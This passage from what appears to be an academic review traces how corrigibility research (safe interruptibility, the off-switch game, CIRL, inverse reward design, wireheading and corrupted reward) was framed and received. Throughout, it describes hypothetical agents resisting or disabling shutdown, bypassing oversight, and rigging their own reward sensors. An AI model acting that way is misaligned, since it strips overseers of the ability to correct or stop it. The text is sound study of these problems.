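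The difference in the designer's goal is especially important because it means the papers address different problems. Soares and colleagues want people to be able to correct an agent whose goal is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is right and ask how to stop interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. Two algorithms that machine learning researchers already knew solve their problem, whereas *Corrigibility* ends with a list of failures. *Safely Interruptible Agents* also had an author at Google DeepMind. Any of these differences could help explain why *Corrigibility* appeared at a workshop and *Safely Interruptible Agents* at a conference that the Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong's employer, called one of the most prestigious in machine learning. We also can't infer from a workshop acceptance how a conference would have judged *Corrigibility*.

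MIRI framed both papers in its own terms. Ahead of the workshop, it announced *Corrigibility* as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". Its announcement of *Safely Interruptible Agents* described the paper as a new angle on corrigibility and explained why corrigibility matters for superintelligent systems. MIRI distinguished interruptibility, which concerns people's interventions in an agent's day-to-day actions, from utility indifference, which concerns changes to its ultimate goals. The same theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa thus appeared under a machine learning framing in the paper and an AGI framing in the announcement. This is an unusually clear case of the framing changing while the content stayed the same, but it doesn't show how reviewers would have reacted to the AGI framing, because UAI had already accepted the paper.

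### The press and the "kill switch"

Journalists paid much more attention to superintelligence than Orseau and Armstrong had. TechRadar's *Don't panic* described a kill switch for "super intelligent systems no matter how big their egos get". ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* reported an attempt to stop AI from ruling over the human race. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* was closer to the paper, explaining that the aim was to keep agents from learning to prevent people from taking control. Motherboard's *Google researchers have come up with an AI kill switch* reported that a couple of common learning methods were already interruptible, which fits awkwardly with its headline.

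Orseau was calmer. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016) quotes him telling the BBC that it was "sane to be concerned" but that the current state of knowledge gave no reason to worry. The coverage shows that introducing a result with restraint does not ensure that others will present it the same way. But the phrase "big red button" came from the paper's own abstract and probably made the headlines easier to write.

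### Self-driving cars at NIPS

The follow-up paper *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is a useful check because it mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the beginning and has public reviews. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues open by noting an argument that reinforcement learning is the closest thing available for reasoning about AGI. They then cite the "big red button" stories and call that description misleading. They write that installing a kill switch is easy and that the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

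Their example is much more ordinary than their first sentence. Adam and Bob sit in two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Both cars get rewards for arriving quickly and penalties for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely and accept the small penalty. Adam can still brake, but he may not dare to on a snowy road. The 2016 definition does not cover this case, in which a car learns from interruptions to another car.

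El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions leave each step of learning unchanged. Given the current estimates, the situation and the action, the next estimate must not depend on how likely an interruption is. Q-learning agents that observe everyone's actions meet this requirement if they explore enough, but agents that observe only their own actions do not. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. The more often the second agent is forced to choose 1, the worse 0 looks to the first, which can't tell why its reward has fallen. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signaling every interruption to all the agents and having them discard what they observed during it.

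NIPS (2017) accepted the paper and published three reviews. One reviewer called it "well motivated" and the car example "pretty good", but wondered whether cars of different brands would share information about interruptions. Another agreed that it was well motivated, said the car example clearly illustrated the need for the research, and wanted to see it published. The third thought it an interesting theoretical extension but complained that it covered "a very limited setting", had no experiments and left out methods that learn from the agent's actual behaviour, such as Sarsa.

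None of the reviewers mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI). When they commented on the motivation in detail, they discussed the cars. If the submitted version began with the same sentence, a brief reference to AGI did not prevent acceptance at a leading machine learning conference, even for a theoretical paper without experiments. But this is weak evidence about an AGI framing on its own, because the reviewers had a practical example to judge instead.

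### Corrigibility at UAI, and in a philosophy journal

Seven years after *Safely Interruptible Agents*, UAI published *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which has a much more open AGI framing. Carey and Everitt begin the abstract by asking how humans can stay in control of "advanced artificial intelligence systems", and name corrigibility in the next sentence. In the introduction, they warn that more capable future systems may resist correction. Their running example is still a chatbot, though a "future, highly competent" one, trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when the user does ask.

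Carey and Everitt replace the informal idea of corrigibility with a property that they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1, along with any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what the person knows, continuing has a lower expected utility for them than stopping.
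- Caution: shutting the agent down always leaves the person with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever stopping would be better, the person asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, which has an expected utility of at least zero.

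This definition is weaker than what Soares and colleagues asked for. It could allow an agent to manipulate people into giving it more computing power while it cured cancer, as long as the overall effect was good enough that a vigilant person would let it continue. But the definition concerns behaviour and its consequences, so a tester doesn't need to know the agent's intentions. Carey and Everitt also find that no earlier algorithm, including utility indifference, meets all the original criteria for corrigibility. They propose their own algorithm, which depends on being able to approximate vigilance and caution in practice.

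UAI was therefore willing to publish work that used the terms "corrigibility" and "advanced AI". But the comparison with 2016 spans seven years, during which the field and its audience changed. *Human Control* also had things that *Corrigibility* lacked, including a general definition and a proof that the definition guarantees a benefit.

In *The shutdown problem*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Thornley (2024) addresses philosophers instead of machine learning researchers. He presents the shutdown problem as part of "constructive decision theory", the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. He admits that the problem is more one of engineering than philosophy, but thinks philosophers should consider it because it is important and interesting, and because they have experience in finding conditions on preferences and proving what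 follows from them. He expects machine learning engineers to work out how to train agents to meet those conditions.

The urgency still comes from AI. Thornley contrasts MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that cannot prevent its own shutdown, with powerful agents that he thinks may not be far off. He mainly changes the vocabulary and which readers he asks for help.

He also proves more general results than Soares and colleagues, covering agents that do not maximise expected utility. In his basic model, an agent can leave the button alone, lower the probability of a press by trying to prevent it, or raise the probability by trying to cause it. Under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. A second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful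 will often have one of these preferences. A third shows that patient agents will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. A safe design must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. On a first look, Thornley finds no condition that a useful agent could clearly violate and whose violation would clearly help keep the agent under control.

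### Use of the 2015 requirements since then

Researchers still use the requirements from *Corrigibility*, sometimes in standard reinforcement learning notation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the shutdown results of Soares and colleagues and Orseau and Armstrong's discussion of interruptibility. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five criteria across a class of environments in which the agent can shut itself down or rewrite its own reward. By contrast, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims a method that meets the requirements on the button and on normal performance, and an extension that deals with the creation of other agents. The two claims need not conflict, because the impossibility result depends on environments where the agent can tamper with its reward.

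*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the requirements. It replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and allows the desired behaviour to vary with the circumstances. It also drops the rule against the agent causing a request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down.

This is a considerable reception for a workshop paper that based its argument on superhuman machines and did not find a solution. But its influence is mostly visible among people already working on AI safety, and it had the advantage of naming the problem early.

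The shutdown problem has meanwhile become an experimental one. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on turning any agent trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, cites both *Corrigibility* and Thornley. It also cites a 2026 journal article by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish on how unfinished tasks can make some leading language models resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues had to justify the problem by describing machines that did not exist, but an author can now introduce it as a fault in existing language models, which is a machine learning framing by the definition used here.

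## The off-switch game and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Soares and colleagues doubted that an agent would accept correction merely because it was uncertain about its own utility function. Stuart Russell and three other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, based two papers on that uncertainty, one presented at NIPS in 2016 and the other at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2017. The papers use mostly the same formal framework, but their introductions are very different.

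### A game in which only the person knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who use a machine they cannot easily interfere with "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. It then gives the examples of King Midas and a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

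Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difficulty the value alignment problem. They cite Bostrom on the long-term implications a solution would have for AI's relationship to humanity, and write that it would also have short-term uses in systems such as self-driving cars and personal assistants. The introduction contains both framings, but the superintelligence framing gets only half a sentence.

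Inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method, infers the reward function that would explain a person's behavior. If a robot adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning, it would want coffee itself. The method also assumes that the person behaves as if the robot were not there. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might instead explain the steps or show it where the spare coffee is.

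Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes the person a player. A CIRL game consists of

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function with an unknown parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
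- a discount on future rewards.

At the start, the person observes θ and the robot does not. In every round both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot therefore has a reason to learn θ, and the person has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information. The robot can base its choices on the current state and its current belief about θ, without remembering the whole history.

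An example about office supplies shows why the person might not behave like an expert working alone. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and that the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, a robot using inverse reinforcement learning infers only that θ is below 0.5. It acts as if θ were 0.25, the middle of that range, and makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each, it infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

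Simulations on a grid gave a similar result. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations by an expert who collected as much reward as possible. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid.

### What the NIPS reviewers said about motivation

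NIPS published four reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Reviewer 3 did not find the theoretical results particularly deep and thought the paper's main value rested on "how realistic/important the new conceptual model is". The reviewer wanted a description of important real-world situations that the model represents, and a motivating example much earlier than page 6, where the first one appeared. The reviewer also pointed out that some readers might not know the story of King Midas.

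The other reviewers said less about motivation:

- Reviewer 1 thought the work novel and potentially useful where a learner can interact with its teacher, but wanted experiments with real data to show that it works in practice.
- Reviewer 2 liked the general framework and the insight about teaching, but found the theoretical results straightforward and some of the proofs imprecise. This reviewer did not discuss why the problem matters.
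- Reviewer 4 called cooperative learning between people and robots an interesting problem, but doubted the paper's novelty and the proofs of two theorems.

None of the reviewers mentioned superintelligence, Bostrom or value alignment. Three said the paper was about a human and a robot, and Reviewer 1 said it was about learning from demonstration. The published version mentions the vacuum robot and the coffee on its first page, so either Reviewer 3 did not count these as examples or the authors added them after the review.

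NIPS accepted the paper, but the reviews show that a machine learning framing can also fail to persuade. Reviewer 3 could not tell which present-day situations the game was supposed to describe, though they did not object to speculation about the future.

### The theorem about the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four authors, reduces the problem to a single decision. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can bypass her oversight and act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Both players receive the same payoff.

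| Robot's choice | She would switch it off | She would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Wait for her decision | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person allows the action if *U* is at least zero and otherwise presses the switch. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative. With a rational person,

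Δ = min { E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }.

The expression on the left is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the one on the right is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, it strictly prefers to wait.

For example, suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The incentive to defer is therefore 2.0, the expected harm that her decision prevents.

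The result depends on her decision carrying information. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about whether the action is good.

Real people are somewhere in between, and the authors model them with a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She allows the action with probability

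1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 2, she allows the +4 action about 88% of the time and the −5 action about 8% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 1.96, still far more than 0.4. In this example, β must rise to about 24 before the robot prefers to act at once, and by then her choices are close to random.

A confident robot tolerates far fewer human mistakes. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is worth +4. Acting at once is worth 3.91, and waiting for a rational person is worth 3.96. But waiting for the person with β = 2 is worth only about 3.48, because she would often block a good action. The robot therefore acts without waiting for her, although the less confident robot would wait.

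Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(*C*).

Here π′ measures how quickly the chance that the person allows the action rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty about that value and with the person's responsiveness to it. A strong expectation about the action weakens this incentive if the person is likely to overrule the robot.

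In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty increased its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. The paper concludes that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

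"The Off-Switch Game" also points out a gap in its model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Superhuman machines and a toddler in a car

The off-switch paper opens much more like *Corrigibility* than like the CIRL paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with the debate over "potential risks from misbehaving AI systems" and quote Turing's 1951 broadcast on the difficulty of controlling an artificial agent with superhuman intelligence. Turing had suggested turning off the power at strategic moments, and they ask how hard that would be. They cite Omohundro's argument that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues because it helps achieve its objective. They add Russell's version, that you can't fetch the coffee if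 you're dead, and remark that switching off an advanced AI system might be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go.

"The Off-Switch Game" presents its game as a way to examine these informal arguments and describes it as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues. It introduces the two players and adds in parentheses that, in the extreme case, one could represent all of humanity and the other all AI systems combined.

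The other examples are more ordinary. In one, an autonomous car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong. In another, later in the paper, a company uses market research to decide how uncertain its product should be about an unknown customer.

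"Human-robot cooperation" therefore describes the paper's mathematics well but its motivation poorly. The mathematics is a cooperative game between players called a human and a robot, and the phrase also fits the keywords on IJCAI's page for the paper, which concern agent theories, coordination and cooperative games. But the paper's opening question is whether people could switch off a machine more intelligent than themselves, and the toddler and the customer appear only after that question is established.

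IJCAI accepted the paper for its main track despite this opening. The reviews are not public, so we can't tell how the referees reacted to the reference to Turing. The paper also contained a short positive theorem in ordinary game theory, while *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper, had no such result.

### *Inverse Reward Design* and its reviews

Smitha Milli joined the four Berkeley authors for a third paper, which has a machine learning framing almost throughout. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduce Alice, an engineer who wants a robot named Rob to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has thought about grass and dirt. Rob then encounters lava, which her reward function does not cover, and may drive straight into it. The authors describe this in the vocabulary of *Concrete Problems*, as a negative side effect of a misspecified reward.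 (A footnote explains that "robot" in the paper means any artificial agent.)

Their proposal is to treat the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she probably chose a function that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If *w* stands for the true reward function and *w̃* for the one she wrote, the probability that she writes *w̃* is proportional to

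exp(β × the expected true reward, under *w*, of a robot that follows *w̃* in the training environment).

A higher β means Alice is better at designing rewards. The robot uses this model to infer a probability distribution over *w* from *w̃*. The training environment contains no lava, so every possible value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot can therefore conclude that Alice's function is not evidence about the value of lava.

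Knowing this is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it considers three values for crossing the lava equally likely: −2, 0 and +3. The short route is worth 5 plus that value, or about 5.3 on average, and a detour is worth 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. In the off-switch game, the uncertain robot waited because the person could tell it more, but here it has nobody to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case, in which the short route is worth 3, so it takes the detour.

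They tested the method on small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. Robots that took the designed reward literally entered the lava more often than robots that used the new method. The method also worked when the robot had no direct indicator for lava and relied on raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the known types, because inferring Alice's intentions from behaviour planned on the sorted terrain is harder than inferring them from the raw readings. Another weakness is that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

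NIPS published three reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Reviewer 1 called the problem important, welcomed "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem" and recommended acceptance, but wanted to see the method used on a real task with a human providing the reward. Reviewer 2 considered the topic highly relevant to NIPS but found the derivation confusing, and raised the score after the authors clarified it. Reviewer 3 thought the problem interesting and relevant to the real world but found the illustration of reward hacking unclear, and suggested the example of a racetrack where the agent earns reward for cutting corners or driving over people.

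Reviewer 1's comment shows that at least one NIPS referee in 2017 regarded value alignment as a legitimate research problem. The authors also use the term, and say in their closing line that they are excited about the paper's contribution to the general study of value alignment, but they do not mention superintelligence.

Several confounders are nearly constant across the three Berkeley papers. They share four authors, acknowledge support from the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Life Institute, and appeared within about two years. Their framing ranges from Turing's superhuman machines to a robot in lava, and leading conferences accepted all three. This is evidence that an AGI framing did not disqualify a paper at the time, at least for researchers of this standing. Acceptance alone cannot show whether the framing had a smaller effect on review scores, and IJCAI did not publish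 the reviews that would be most useful.

### Carey's objection

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the person might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a faulty model to future work, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), funded by MIRI, examines them. The paper's opening refers to an "advanced AI system", but the fault it studies is an ordinary programming mistake, a plus sign instead of a minus.

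His game builds on an earlier model by Milli and the Berkeley group in which a person recommends actions and the robot decides whether to follow the advice. The robot can choose a safe action worth 1, or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot always prefers the risky action, whatever the person recommends or it learns about θ.

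In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The best possible reward in the remaining cases is 2, so the expected value is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

Letting the person recommend a shutdown does not help. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but it expects a positive reward from continuing under either value. It therefore has no reason to obey. Carey considers several repairs:

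- Engineers could hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The person first recommends the safe action, which a working robot takes for a reward of 1. A faulty robot ignores this but then obeys the shutdown command, for a reward of 0. The game is now worth 0.9.
- If the robot can find a route that avoids the point where shutdown is possible, the faulty robot takes that route and the loss of 50 returns.
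- A large reward for shutting down would remove the incentive to avoid it, but working robots would then shut down too and produce nothing.
- A simple version of utility indifference works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little. It fails if avoiding the button earns the robot a little, for example because it can use the button's hardware for something else.

Carey chose the numbers to make the game a losing one. With a milder error, the robot would do less harm but still ignore the shutdown instruction. He disputes only the idea that the theorem could replace a working shutdown button. People need the button most when something in the system has gone wrong, but the theorem applies only if particular parts have not. To satisfy its assumptions in practice, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which would require an intractable amount of computation.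 Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that has verifiable code and still works when the rest of the system contains large errors.

Milli and her co-authors had already proposed a partial safeguard, in which the robot obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model predicts the person's choices, and keeps obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey replies that the same error can corrupt the check. If the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, it will predict the person's choices perfectly and then carry out the bad one.

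Later authors have mostly treated the objection as a limit of the model. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lists Carey's paper among work that relaxes the original assumptions. Carey relaxes the assumption that person and machine have exactly the same payoffs, which the 2024 paper keeps. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the robot's calibrated uncertainty a condition for the result and notes that overconfidence weakens the result. Neither paper offers a way to obtain the correct model that Carey thinks engineers will lack.

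### Off switches and assistants in recent papers

Papers about the off switch still tend to begin with advanced AI. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, cite Omohundro and *Corrigibility* and argue that the most worrying machines may know much more than the people supervising them. But their first example is about deleting files. An assistant knows whether a piece of code suits version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

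| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user must decide without knowing which code it has. The code is worth −1 on average if she has version 1.0, so she stops it, and 2 on average if she has version 2.0, so she allows it. The pair then earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs code for version 1.0 immediately and waits only when it has code for version 2.0, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user for her own benefit. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less.

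This example would work just as well in a paper that never mentioned advanced AI. So would the risotto example in Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. The paper opens by warning that a system that resists being switched off poses a significant risk. In the example, a robot proposes a new risotto recipe and must decide whether to cook it, ask the person first or do nothing. It has learned the person's taste from comparisons, such as a preference for 6.5 units of butter over 3.5. Benavoli and colleagues use a standard statistical learning method to show that the robot will not disable its off switch only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

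*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to every option in an assistance game, the general term for games like CIRL, and so treats shutdown as a special case. *The Oversight Game* (2025) derives the off-switch game as a special case of a model in which an agent chooses whether to act alone or ask a person. The agent in this model learns from rewards when to ask, so its incentive to ask does not come from built-in uncertainty about what the person wants.

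The AGI framing is strongest in Conitzer (2026), *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Conitzer begins with the concern that advanced AI will prevent people from turning it off, and quotes Russell's coffee example. He considers a mechanism that would shut a system down once its general capability reached a certain level, much as a safety valve opens at a certain pressure. One danger is that the system might make major changes to the world to ensure its own shutdown plan succeeded. The mechanism matters only for systems that become very capable, so a household robot could not illustrate it.

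Work on assistance games in general has moved closer to commercial AI. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents these games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. RLHF may reward deception because raters can be fooled. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the user's actual goal, which removes the incentive to deceive.

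They built an assistant for the game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the player wants. In simulation, a model of a human player completed 71% of a house in about 200 actions alone, and 80% in 158 actions with the assistant. If the assistant built a wall too high and the player broke one block, the assistant could infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

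Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that few researchers had used assistance games to train AI assistants because planning under uncertainty seemed computationally intractable and the method needs an accurate model of human behaviour. Earlier studies had usually considered around ten possible goals or fewer. If Laidlaw and colleagues are right, the slow uptake of CIRL had more to do with computation than with the motivation offered for it. Russell and Dragan co-wrote the Laidlaw paper, which ICML published.

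Russell also co-wrote a more theoretical paper on the computational problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) opens with two cooperative agents who have unequal information, and mentions assistive AI as one of several applications. It gives efficient algorithms that let a person and an assistant learn to cooperate over many rounds. These algorithms guarantee that the pair's long-run average reward is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

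Robotics researchers now also use the word "corrigible". In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) motivate their work by saying that robots need to adapt to their users, and they call corrigibility a key requirement for long-term safety. In their example, a robot helps someone stack blocks into one of two shapes. The shape the person wants requires the next block to go on the side, while the other shape allows it to go on the side or on top.

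Suppose the robot initially gives the correct shape a probability *b*. If the person puts the block on the side, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises this probability to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). Starting from 0.3, it reaches only 0.46, so the robot still builds the wrong shape. Putting the block on top would only make the robot more confident in the wrong shape. So the person cannot correct the robot, even though it never resists and has no off switch to disable.

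Lazarski and Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that people choose their actions partly to communicate. Someone who wanted the other shape would have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block on the side now identifies the correct shape. Other researchers had worried that such a robot would go wrong if people were not trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fisac answer that the robot still responds more readily to what people do, which gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. That answer concerns mistakes about how people signal their goals, and would not help with Carey's robot, whose reward function has the wrong sign.

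## Wireheading, corrupted reward and reward tampering

Carey's robot misbehaved because a programmer had given it a faulty reward function. Even a correct reward can fail if something distorts it before it reaches the agent, and the agent itself may cause the distortion. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University wrote three papers on these problems between 2016 and 2021. They motivated the first with superintelligence, the second with faulty sensors and software, and the third with both.

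### A chess agent that rigs its own sensor

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter ask how to design good goals for "arbitrarily intelligent agents". They begin by crediting Bostrom with a convincing argument that superintelligent agents need robust goals. In the conclusion, they cite Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil among those who think it is only a matter of time before people build systems far beyond the human level.

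Their example is an agent that plays chess for a reward of 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win. A sufficiently intelligent one will realise it can change its sensors to always report the maximum reward, which is called wireheading.

An earlier proposal was to give the agent a utility function over states of the world. The agent would then aim for a winning position on the board and gain nothing from a false report. But that function is hard to write for a vague goal such as making people happy, and harder still if the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers cannot interpret. Everitt and Hutter therefore keep the reward, which is easy to provide, but their agent treats it as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function.

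This change is not enough by itself. Suppose the agent can steer the game to a neutral position or lose on purpose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values losing at +1. Both value the neutral position at 0. If the agent loses and rigs its sensor to report 1, only the second function fits the report. The agent would then be certain that losing was the goal, so it values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0.

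Everitt and Hutter block the plan with a constraint on actions. The agent has two sets of beliefs about any state *s*. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will observe the reward *r* there, and *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that *r* is what the state is really worth, given what it believes about the true utility function. With working sensors, the two should agree. The agent may take an action only if

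*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

for every reward *r* and every state *s* that the action might produce.

In the example, the rigged sensor is certain to report 1, so *B* is 1 while *C* is only 1/3, and the constraint forbids the action. Losing with an unrigged sensor is allowed, but has a value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove in general that a permitted action's value depends only on the states it may lead to and the agent's current beliefs about their utility, not on the observed reward.

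The agent can still learn from rewards. Everitt and Hutter compare it to a person looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change the person's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Wireheading is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as wireheading or find out whether the agent believes its sensors are faulty. In a 20-state toy simulation, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constraint limited the new agent to states with working sensors. However, the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensors work. Everitt and Hutter suggest ways to achieve this agreement but leave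 open how to do it reliably.

### From self-delusion to sensory errors

A year later, the same two authors worked with Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind. The abstract of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) begins with the remark that "No real-world reward function is perfect" and blames sensory errors and software bugs. The introduction starts with a cleaning robot and the difficulty of measuring cleanliness. Four examples follow:

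- An agent trained on a boat racing game went round in circles in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.
- A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.
- An intelligent agent takes over its reward channel.
- A CIRL robot misreads its supervisor's behaviour in one situation and concludes that she wants to stay there.

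Of the four cases, only the boat race had actually happened. Wireheading is now just one of the four, and Everitt and colleagues explain why. They write that earlier work had mainly studied wireheading, with the notable exception of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which argued that corrupted rewards would probably affect systems much more limited than highly capable agents. This is direct evidence that the practical agenda of 2016 influenced how other researchers presented a problem they were already working on.

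The formal model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function *C*ₛ, which turns the true reward in state *s* into the reward that the agent observes. The function turns every reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged wherever the sensor works. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

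The 2016 paper already had such a function, called the "self-delusion function", which also takes the true reward of a state and returns the observed one. The older name suggests an agent that fools itself, whereas "corruption" applies equally well to a wet sensor. The function therefore moved almost unchanged from an AGI framing to a machine learning framing, but the theorems built on it differ because the later paper is about an agent that learns over many steps.

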